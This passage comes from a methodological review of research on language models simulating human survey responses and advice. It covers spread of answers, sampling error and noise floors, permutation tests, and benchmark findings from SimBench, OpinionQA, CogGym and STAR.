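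According to the previous table, recovered signal should fall when a model switches from best guesses to random draws, so a fall is not always a fault. But Ahn and colleagues used temperature zero for the fine-tuned model in the new studies, so it was not drawing answers at random, and its item means were also much worse. Peng and colleagues had also found that this model followed instructions less well. Another version, with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed output format, had an average error in item means of only 9.5 points, but its answers still explained less about individuals than the original model's did.

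### How far richer personas help

More information about a person improves predictions. In the new studies, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models did no better, explaining between 2.2% and 3.4% with the full record.

The language models did not use all the information in the records. Ahn and colleagues fitted a conventional regression to the same records and to other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variance in the new studies and 15.4% on the repeated questions, two to three times as much as the language models did. The regression had an advantage, since the language models were not given anyone's answers to the question. But it still explained far less than the 61.2% of the variance that was stable, which suggests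 that the records had limited value for predicting these answers.

Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more flexible statistical method. Even when trained on 650 people's answers to each question, the method had an average correlation below 0.29. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation. A twin's predictions, though weak, can therefore be useful for ranking people when a researcher has no answers to a new question.

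How closely a record relates to the question matters more than how long the record is. The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about people's own support for policies. They recovered only 0.4 points on 29 questions outside that task, although people's answers to those questions contained almost as much of this signal. The records include party, ideology and religion, which are related to political attitudes. A person's general personality scores may be of little use in predicting how they will respond to a particular lottery.

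In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested which facts to put in a persona. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany, with 20 questions from each, half of them divisive and half with broad agreement. Six models answered as the surveys' participants, with each participant described by five attributes. The researchers chose the attributes for each question in several ways, including asking the model which ones mattered most.

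Personas brought the simulated distributions closer to the human ones, and the match was better on divisive questions than on questions with broad agreement. Without personas, the pattern reversed, which would make sense if the model may simply give its default answer every time. Personas worked best when they contained the attributes that best predicted people's answers in the survey data, rather than attributes chosen by the language models.

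However, that method of choosing attributes requires human answers to the target question or a similar one. A researcher who has answers to the target question already has the distribution the model is supposed to predict. Fröhling and colleagues also compared only whole populations, using Jensen–Shannon distance, so their results don't show whether relevant attributes improve predictions of individuals.

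### Agents built from interviews

The best evidence for simulating individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 answers as each participant. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it.

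An earlier version reported that the agents were 85% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers to the General Social Survey. That ratio has the same weakness as the twins' 88%, because giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75% of human consistency. The current version reports this baseline, so it is possible to calculate how much of the distance from the baseline to the human retest each method covers:

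| Prediction | Answers matched | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

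Demographics barely improved on guessing the most common answer, but interviews and survey answers helped a great deal. Agents given both interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with a simulation that had no information about that person (64%), whereas Peng and colleagues' twins showed the opposite pattern. The SD ratio rose from 0.70 with demographics to 0.87 with both sources, so these agents gained both spread and individual accuracy.

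The human retest is a useful reference but not a strict maximum. A person's earlier answer contains noise, so a best guess can predict their later answer more accurately. Similarly, if a coin is biased toward heads, always calling heads is right more often than calling heads only as often as it comes up.

The agents probably did better than the twins partly because their information was closer to the questions. In the survey condition, Park and colleagues gave the model a person's answers to questions from the same survey, excluding the one it had to predict. They also removed survey questions that closely duplicated an interview question, but the interviews still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The amount of material mattered less, since removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy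 only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The same explanation may account for the success of fine-tuning. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same questions they later tested. The trained model matched 75.2% of answers, up from 69.0% before training, and the spread of its answers moved closer to the human spread. In Ahn and colleagues' data on social science experiments, a fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations for studies in its training data but 0.7% for new ones. An untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively. Training on a question can teach a model how different people answer it, but that knowledge may not carry over to new questions.

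Richer records also did not help with economic games, in which participants divided or invested real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for agents with interviews and survey answers and 0.27 for agents with demographics. Predicting the sample mean for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so neither kind of agent did meaningfully better. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

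## Sampling error and how many answers are needed

An SD ratio or distance calculated from a sample of answers includes sampling error, so a model can look too narrow or too far from people by chance. Averages need less data than these measures. If a model answers 1,000 items once each, the random errors largely cancel in its overall average, but one answer per item gives no information about the spread on any item.

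In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an average settles after very few runs. Their benchmark, CogGym, contains 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning in a form that both people and models can take. For one model, Gemma 4 26B, they raised the number of runs per question from 5 to 50, and the R² (squared correlation) between its mean answers and the human means only moved from 0.49 to 0.48.

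Human surveys also measure spread less reliably than means. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, studied 22 new questions in a survey of 1,161 Baltimore-area residents. They split the respondents into random halves 1,000 times and compared the order of the questions in the two halves. The typical correlation was 0.98 when they ranked questions by mean answer and 0.92 when they ranked them by variance. Ranking the variances as reliably as the means would take about four times as many respondents, by the standard formula for how reliability grows with sample size.

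### How precise an SD ratio is

For answers that roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the logarithm of the SD ratio is approximately

SE = √(1/(2(n − 1)) + 1/(2(m − 1)))

where n is the number of human answers to an item and m the number of model answers. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × SE) gives a 95% interval:

| Human answers | Model answers | Likely range if the true ratio is 1 | Interval around an observed 0.85 |
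|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.64–1.57 | 0.54–1.33 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.82–1.22 | 0.70–1.04 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.86–1.16 | 0.73–0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.94–1.06 | 0.80–0.90 |

With 100 model answers and 100 human answers, the ratio's margin of error is about 20%, so a ratio of 0.85 may be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 6%. Extra model answers are inexpensive to collect, but if only 100 people answered, even an unlimited number of model answers would leave a margin of about 14%.

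On bounded scales, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the error in the standard deviation. When people spread evenly over a five-point scale, no answer can lie far from the mean, and the error is about 40% smaller than the formula gives. When 95% of people say yes and 5% say no, the standard deviation depends on a few answers, and the error is almost three times as large as the formula gives. A bootstrap avoids the assumption of normality. The researcher repeatedly draws samples of the same size from the observed answers, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio each time.

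On a bounded scale, the largest possible spread also depends on the mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can reach 2 if the mean is 3, but only 0.87 if the mean is 4.8. A model whose answers are near the top of the scale will therefore have a low SD ratio partly because its mean is too high.

Neither the formula nor the bootstrap works when every model answer is the same, because the observed standard deviation is zero. The researcher can still calculate an upper limit on the probability of a different answer. At 95% confidence, that limit is 14% after 20 identical answers and 3% after 100, so 20 runs can't establish that a model never gives a minority answer.

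### Why small panels understate disagreement

Suppose people divide exactly evenly on a dilemma with two options. Ten raters will split 5–5 only about a quarter of the time. In every other case one option has a majority, so the share choosing the more popular option averages more than 50%:

| Number of answers | Average share for the more popular option | Chance of an 80–20 split or wider |
|---|---|---|
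| 10 | 62% | 11% |
| 20 | 59% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 54% | Under 0.001% |

One benchmark of advice uses ten raters and twenty model samples per dilemma. If people and the model were both evenly split, an evaluation of this size would on average show 62% agreement among people and 59% among the model's answers, so the model would look slightly more varied. Entropy has the same problem, because small samples make answers look more concentrated than they are.

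Panels of ten raters can also make evenly split dilemmas look settled. Among 1,000 such dilemmas, at least eight of the ten raters would agree on about 109. Researchers who treated those as matters of consensus would penalise a model for correctly dividing its answers.

One remedy is to measure the share of rater pairs who give different answers, which averages 50% on an evenly split dilemma whatever the size of the panel. Another is to compare the ten raters with random sets of ten model answers, so that both measures of spread have the same bias.

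### Why distances between samples are too large

Sampling error can make a mean too high or too low, but a distance can't fall below zero, so two samples from the same population almost always appear to differ. For a yes/no question, Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, gives the approximate average distance between two such samples as

√(2/π) × √(θ(1 − θ)(1/n + 1/m))

where θ is the share of the population that answers yes. With an even split and 100 answers on each side, it is 0.056. With ten raters and twenty model samples, it is about 0.15. More options raise it further. If five options are equally popular, two samples of 100 have an average total variation distance of about 0.11. Sampling error of this kind also explains why Meister and colleagues' 30 perfect draws would score 0.115.

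Adding items doesn't remove the bias, because the errors are all positive and so don't cancel out. A perfect model tested on 1,000 evenly split dilemmas, with ten raters and twenty samples each, would get an average distance of 0.15 rather than zero, with a very small margin of error. A bootstrap interval doesn't remove the bias either. Hung points out that the bootstrap draws from samples that already differ by chance, so its results centre on a distance above zero.

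Hung recommends a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the distance between the human and model answers.
2. Put all the answers into one pool and randomly relabel them as "human" or "model", keeping the original sample sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between the relabelled groups, and repeat many times.
4. Count how often the relabelled distance is at least as large as the real one.

If relabelled distances are rarely as large as the observed distance, chance is an unlikely explanation for it. Subtracting the average relabelled distance from the observed distance shows roughly how much of it exceeds sampling error, although Hung warns that the result is not an unbiased estimate of the true distance.

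A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the spreads match. In Hung's simulations with two-dimensional data, the test detected an SD ratio of about 0.83 only 24% of the time, and a ratio of about 0.64 99% of the time. A verbalised distribution has no individual answers to relabel, so researchers can instead draw samples as large as the human one from the model's percentages and measure how far those samples fall from the percentages.

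### Noise floors and human split halves

The noise floor is the distance that sampling error alone would produce between two samples from the same distribution. Researchers often estimate it by dividing the human respondents at random and measuring the distance between the halves. CogGym includes such a reference. Its scores run from 0 for a perfect match to 1, and the researchers used Wasserstein distance for numerical answers and a Jensen–Shannon measure for choices:

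| | Text tasks | Image tasks | Video tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Even spread over all possible answers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The human reference that Wu, Wang and colleagues used makes models look better than they are. On text tasks, the best models appear to be only twice as far from people as people are from each other. The researchers measured the distance between people by splitting them into random halves and averaging over 100 splits, using items with at least ten individual answers. Both halves are noisy because each contains only half the people. The model comparison is less noisy because it uses the full human sample and a verbalised distribution, which has no sampling error from a limited number of draws.

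By Hung's formula, the distance between two halves of a sample is about twice the sampling error from comparing the full sample with fixed percentages. A perfect prediction would therefore score nearer 0.025 than 0.05 on text tasks. The best models score 0.10, about four times 0.025. Wu, Wang and colleagues give a correction for the halving, the Spearman–Brown formula 2r/(1 + r), but it applies to correlations, not distances.

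A split-half floor can also be too low when there are few model answers. With 300 human answers, the floor is about right for a comparison with 100 model answers, but with 20 model answers the sampling error is twice the floor. Researchers should therefore simulate the floor using the same sample sizes as their comparison.

Splitting one sample in half also misses differences between studies. When Wu, Wang and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the R² between the new and original means averaged 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the wider set of experiments, the split-half references were between 0.92 and 0.95. People recruited later, through another website, may differ from the original participants more than two random halves of one sample differ from each other.

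The CogGym table also measures how well models describe human answers, not how varied their own answers are. When the researchers sampled ten answers per item from Gemini 3.1 Pro, its median distance on text tasks rose from 0.11 to 0.29. Sampling ten answers would add some error even for a perfect model, but Gemini's answers also varied too little. Its repeated answers had 38% of the variability of human answers, compared with 10% for Claude Opus and 72% for GPT-5.2, the highest of the models tested.

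Comparing two halves of the human sample can show that a human result is too noisy to test a model against. When Bafna and colleagues ranked their 22 questions by the gap between conservatives and liberals, the two human halves correlated at only 0.35. GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.08 with the human ranking is therefore weak evidence about the model. On variance, the human halves correlated at 0.92, so GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.31 is much stronger evidence of a failure. The simulated answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people.

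Researchers can also split a model's own answers to check how much the distance between human and model texts changes by chance. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) does this before attributing any change in that distance to training.

### Items, respondents and survey weights

A study with 1,000 answers may have far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. If 50 people answer 20 questions each, and any two answers from the same person correlate at 0.1, the 1,000 answers estimate an overall mean only about as precisely as 345 independent answers would. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole respondents, with all their answers, and a permutation test should relabel whole respondents, as Hung advises.

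If the conclusion is about dilemmas or survey questions in general, the bootstrap should resample items as well, because otherwise the interval applies only to the items in the test. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which compares how people and models categorise images, resamples on two factors 10,000 times.

Adding items is often more useful than adding answers per item. Suppose the true log SD ratio varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.3, and sampling error with 100 answers per side has a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten items, the standard error of the average is 0.10. Collecting 1,000 answers per side lowers it only to 0.095, while using 40 items with 100 answers per side lowers it to 0.05.

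Survey weights reduce the amount of information further, because some people count more than others. If w is each respondent's weight, the effective sample size is approximately

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the earlier example of 300 younger and 700 older respondents, weighting each age group to half of the population makes the 1,000 answers about as precise as a simple random sample of 840. Pew's margin of error of 1.6 points implies that its 5,119 respondents gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 3,750. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether conclusions hold under other plausible weightings, especially when the difference between two models is smaller than the uncertainty in the human answers.

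### Other wordings, and how many simulated answers to use

If a model answers yes in half of 1,000 runs of one prompt, the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 53%. This interval accounts only for random variation between runs of that exact prompt. A different wording could change the share of yes answers by much more, and another 10,000 runs of the original prompt wouldn't reveal that.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. The versions differed in model, temperature or reasoning settings, amount of demographic detail, and how the questions were grouped. They varied substantially in how well they matched the human distributions, and versions that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. A researcher who tries many versions and reports only the best one will therefore overstate how well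 the method works.

With 1,000 runs available, running each of ten wordings 100 times would be more informative than running one wording 1,000 times. As with the order of options, the researcher should calculate the spread within each wording before pooling the answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a permutation test for whether a change of prompt has a real effect. The test compares how similar answers are within one prompt and across two prompts, then shuffles the answers between prompts to estimate the difference that chance alone would produce.

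Using more simulated answers can make conclusions about people worse. If 50% of people support a policy and a model's answers show 60% support, 50 simulated answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%, which includes the human figure. With 1,000 answers, the interval narrows to about 57% to 63% and excludes it. The extra answers make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the model's error.

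Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give a method for choosing the number of simulated answers. They use questions that people have already answered to find how many simulated answers they can include before the resulting confidence intervals miss the human results too often. This number also measures the model's quality. If it is 50, the simulated answers provide about as much certainty as 50 real respondents, however many answers the model could generate. The method guarantees the intervals' coverage only on average across questions, and only if new questions resemble those used to choose the number.

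### Repeatable results can still be wrong

A model that gives the same answer every time is perfectly repeatable, even if its answers don't match people's. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr measured repeatability and agreement with people separately, in a study summarised in *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They surveyed a new sample of people about plant-based meat in each of three weekly waves, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covered 123 survey variables.

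Generating many respondents from a single prompt gave an average consistency pass rate of 0.59 across waves. Building the sample one respondent at a time raised it to 0.75. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, reached 0.86, almost the same as the human samples' 0.87. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions.

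Repeatability also depended on what was measured. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while product perceptions and relationships between variables were much less so. A stable average therefore does not guarantee that the rest of a simulated dataset will replicate.

### A reporting checklist

Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state what a model is supposed to match, whom they sampled, how they collected the human and model answers, and which statistic tests the claim. A study of spread should also report:

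- The number of human and model answers per item and per group, and the effective sample size after weighting.
- The model version, exact prompts, temperature and number of refusals.
- Means and a measure of spread for each item, with intervals, and the number of items on which the model never varied.
- Each distance beside a noise floor for the same sample sizes and a simple baseline, such as an even split.
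- Whether the intervals come from resampling respondents, items or both.
- Results for each wording and order of options, before any pooling.
- Repeatability and agreement with people as separate figures.
- How many set-ups the researchers tried, and whether they chose one before seeing the human answers. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions before the survey began, which also ruled out the possibility that the model had memorised the results.

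## What tests on opinions, choices and advice have found

In tests of opinions, choices and advice, models released between 2022 and 2026 have usually given a narrower spread of answers than people do, especially on questions that divide people. The size of the measured gap depends partly on whether researchers ask a model for its own answer or for an estimate of how people would answer.

### The first opinion tests

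OpinionQA (2023) takes its questions from 15 polls of Pew's American panel. Santurkar and colleagues compared the human answers with models' token probabilities. Their alignment score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, so a perfect match scores 1. By this measure, each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models, which were from the GPT-3 generation, matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

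OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. The researchers compared its answers with sharpened versions of the human distributions, in which almost everyone in each political group gave that group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. If the researchers had compared only the most common answers, they would have found that the model represented Democrats very well.

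The base models scored higher, but probably not because they had learned more about Americans. One of the smallest, ada, had the highest score for every income and ideology group. For people earning less than $30,000, it scored 0.833, compared with 0.801 for the much larger davinci and 0.692 for text-davinci-003. Answers spread evenly over a scale are never very far from the human ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that base models' answers were close to even on almost every question.

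GlobalOpinionQA combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. Durmus and colleagues used it to test one of Anthropic's early assistants. They scored its similarity to each country as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the assistant's distribution of answers and the country's. The assistant's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, and stayed closest to such countries even when the researchers asked the questions in Russian.

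Naming a country in the prompt changed the assistant's answers, but did not always make them match that country's answers. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The assistant gave that option a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 73.9% when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond. "Morally acceptable" then got 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

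### SimBench: 20 datasets on one scale

Early studies used different questions and scores, so their results were hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets in a common multiple-choice format. They include OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as well as choices between gambles, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires, joke ratings and factual quizzes. The participants came from more than 130 countries. In 7,167 test cases, the model predicts the answers of a dataset's whole sample, such as US crowd workers. In another 6,343, it predicts the answers of a group that shares one characteristic, such as people aged 30 to 49.

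Post-trained models wrote a percentage for each option, while the researchers read base models' token probabilities. The score compares the model's total variation distance (TV) from the human answers with that of an even split:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split))

Suppose people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three options. An even split is 0.37 away from the human answers, and a model that predicts 50%, 30% and 20% is 0.20 away, so the model scores 45. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction worse than an even split scores below zero.

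The formula fails when people split evenly, because it then divides by zero, so Hu and colleagues replaced the denominator with its average over the whole dataset. Predicting an even split still scores zero for the dataset, but not for each question. If the average is 0.35, that prediction scores 100 on a question where people split evenly and −43 on a two-option question where everyone agrees.

The 45 models date from spring 2025 or earlier. These scores show the range:

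| Model | Type | SimBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Post-trained | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Post-trained | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Post-trained | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Post-trained | 28.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Base | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Base | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Post-trained | −21.4 |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 40, meaning its error was about 40% lower than that of a guess that divides answers evenly among the options. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than the even split. Larger models generally did better. The post-trained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored −0.2, 16.6 and 28.4, a gain of about five points per doubling in size.

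More reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SimBench score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length before answering, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it used more reasoning effort. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step about the group lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rules of thumb. Background knowledge may matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of advanced mathematics.

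### Which answers models predict best

Models did best on surveys of attitudes and self-descriptions, scoring up to about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between models' stated values and their simulated choices.

Sampling error explains part of the shortfall on gambles, because that dataset has an average of only 17 human answers per question. By Hung's formula, even a perfect prediction of an evenly divided population would differ from the split among 17 answers by about 0.10 on average, so it would score well below 100. Sampling error is much smaller on OpinionQA, which has more than 5,000 answers per question.

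Even the best models often did worse than a guess that split answers evenly among the options on three datasets: a questionnaire about Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), one about conspiracy beliefs, and a collection of joke ratings. Sampling error can't explain the result for jokes, which had an average of 779 ratings each. Hu and colleagues suggest the cause is post-training, which discourages models from expressing unusual or disapproved views. That may explain the first two results, but it is less clear why post-training would affect predictions of which jokes people find funny. The raters had chosen to use a joke-recommendation website, so their tastes may also differ from the general public's.

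One exception to this pattern is GPT-4.1, which scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, far above other leading models. Whatever prevents models from predicting disapproved views therefore affects some models and views more than others.

Predictions for specific groups were less accurate than predictions for everyone. Hu and colleagues compared the two on the same questions for five leading models, and the loss ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. It also depended on how the prompt defined the group:

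| Characteristic that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers had picked the questions on which groups differed most, so losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. Religion and politics may also be hard because their labels lead models to give stereotyped answers, as in the studies of party labels.

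### Instruction tuning helps on consensus and hurts on disagreement

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly split.

Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. Beyond that point, the tuned models scored lower than the base models. For two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76–24, so a majority of 60% or 70% falls in the range where tuning lowered the score.

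The researchers then estimated how much of the effect came from narrower predictions. One regression measured how tuning changed the entropy of a model's predictions, and another measured how the score depended on both tuning and that entropy. Both adjusted for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed. Tuning changed the score in two opposite ways:

- It lowered the normalised entropy of predictions by 0.11. Because higher entropy went with better scores, this cost 1.74 points.
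- With entropy held constant, tuned models scored 6.46 points higher. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to better following of instructions and personas.

The net gain of 4.72 points explains how the best simulators can be tuned models even though tuning does harm on divisive questions.

But the gain of 6.46 points also includes the effect of a change in method, because the tuned models wrote percentages and the base models did not. Scores based on the tuned models' token probabilities were much lower for every model tested this way, and often far below zero. The loss of 1.74 points therefore applies to the models' estimates of human answers. Tuning probably removes much more spread from the models' own answers.

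The base models' advantage on divisive questions may also have little to do with knowledge of people. Overall, Llama-3.1-70B scored barely better than a guess that splits evenly across the answers, and such a guess is nearly perfect where people are evenly divided. Plotting the even split's score beside those of the 13 pairs at each level of entropy would show how much of the advantage comes from guessing evenly.

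Training on human behaviour had a different effect from general tuning. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5. The base model scored 1.2 and the instruction-tuned model scored 16.6. Like the base model, Centaur did best where people disagreed.

### Results from newer models

Tests of models released after SimBench use other questions and scores. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) ran twelve models through 30 tests about online security and privacy. GPT-5 models averaged 59.9 and GPT-4.1 models 57.0, a difference often within the margin of error. Extra reasoning again did not help GPT-5, which scored 59.1 with medium reasoning and 60.0 with minimal reasoning. OpenAI's smallest versions averaged 60.3 and its larger ones 56.5, so the gain from size in SimBench does not carry over to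 every subject.

The problem persists in models from late 2026. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares Chiron, a model built to predict human behaviour, with general models that include Claude Opus 5.5. Each model simulated the participants in 15 social science studies held out for testing. The average error in the distributions of answers was 0.076 for Chiron and between 0.125 and 0.164 for the general models.

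The same paper describes how a narrow spread can distort experimental results. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by half a point, both among people and among simulated participants. If the standard deviation is 1 for people and 0.5 for the simulation, d is 0.5 for people but 1.0 for the simulation. The message looks twice as effective in the simulation, even though average support rose by the same amount in both. Chiron's wider spread gave smaller and more accurate effects.

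### Advice on personal dilemmas

In surveys and experiments, researchers ask a model to stand in for other people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead tested what models recommend when a user asks for help. Their benchmark, STAR, covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

The researchers, most of them at Google, started with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", and kept the 155 that could be turned into advice. A model wrote 16 short requests for each statement. In each request, a user must choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one request, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this fear to an equally frightened team or stay composed.

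Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept only the 2,262 that all three approved. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers also gave them 100 scenarios with the wrong statements attached. The checkers rejected 87% of these, compared with 8% of the normal ones.

For each scenario, ten raters from a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, then said which action was preferable. Raters could also call the two actions about equal, which they did 7% of the time. The researchers counted that answer as half a vote for each action.

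The 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each answered every request 20 times at a temperature of 1. The prompt limited replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one action. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the action each reply recommended, and its decisions matched the researchers' in all 100 replies they checked.

On scenarios that split the raters evenly, an average of more than 91% of a single model's 20 answers favoured the same action. Many models nearly always gave the same recommendation.

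The small size of the panels can't explain this result. Some scenarios that split ten raters evenly would show a majority in a larger sample, but rarely one this large. If 91% of people preferred one action, a panel of ten would split 5–5 in only about one of every 1,000 scenarios.

Switching between assistants would not restore much of the variety. When one answer was taken from each of ten models from different families, to match the ten raters, average agreement never fell below 83%. If the models' leanings were unrelated, agreement on evenly split scenarios would have been about 62%. The models must therefore share many leanings. Using only one model per developer gave similar results.

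A leaning that models share is not always the majority's. Where 80% to 90% of raters agreed, even the strongest models recommended the other action in roughly 15% to 20% of scenarios, and small models often did little better than chance. The public may be divided on some of these scenarios, since ten raters can split 8–2 by luck. Luck is less likely to explain other cases. In one, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but had not yet checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters said to wait, but Grok 4 said to book.

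Models' descriptions of themselves also predicted their advice poorly. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but on scenarios that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

Taubenfeld and colleagues call the comparison with human answers a "diagnostic" tool rather than a target. They do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population's views, and they leave open what it should do when people disagree. They note that users value consistent answers, but that a model advising millions of people can push all of them in the same direction.

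STAR also measures only what users hear when they insist on a clear recommendation, because the models had to choose. Without that requirement, most models replied that both actions were possible. An ordinary reply might present both sides and still lean towards one, as the researchers found in many of the replies they read.

### Ratings on a graded scale

SimBench and STAR use fixed options, and STAR has only two, so neither directly shows how far apart ratings are. *AI as Respondent*, by Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, used a graded scale. In two existing surveys, 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had read descriptions of families and rated how close each family came to an ideal. The descriptions, called vignettes, varied in features such as income, communication within the family and respect from the community. The researchers gave the same vignettes to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude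 3.5 and DeepSeek in English and Chinese, with personas built from real respondents.

The models broadly reproduced the direction and order of the effects found in people. Both gave higher ratings to families with higher incomes and better communication. But the variance of the models' ratings was between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, so the SD ratio is between 0.65 and 0.94.

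These ratios may understate the loss of variation. Ratings vary both because the families differ and because people disagree about the same family. The models gave too much weight to communication and respect, which widens the gaps between ratings of different families. If the reported variances pool ratings of all the families, the models' ratings of any single family must have varied even less than the ratios suggest. The models also failed to reproduce the differences between men's and women's ratings.

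Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found a similar loss of spread on two questions from a 2020 US election survey, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models gave too few minority opinions within simulated groups. The models' accuracy also changed with how finely the researchers divided the population, which they call a failure of structural consistency.

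### Why scores differ between tests

The studies agree that models lose the most spread where people disagree, but their scores can't be compared directly. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model writes "60% and 40%" when asked about the population, but picks A every time when asked for its own answer. The two outputs get very different scores:

| | Written percentages | Repeated answers | Even split |
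|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA alignment | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| SimBench score for this one question | 100 | −300 | 0 |
| STAR agreement (60% for people) | 60% | 100% | 50% |

An alignment of 0.60 is low, given that an even split would get 0.90. Models did poorly on OpinionQA's questions in 2023, but their results on those questions were among the best in SimBench two years later. The models had improved, but they were also writing percentages instead of choosing an option, which helps explain the difference.

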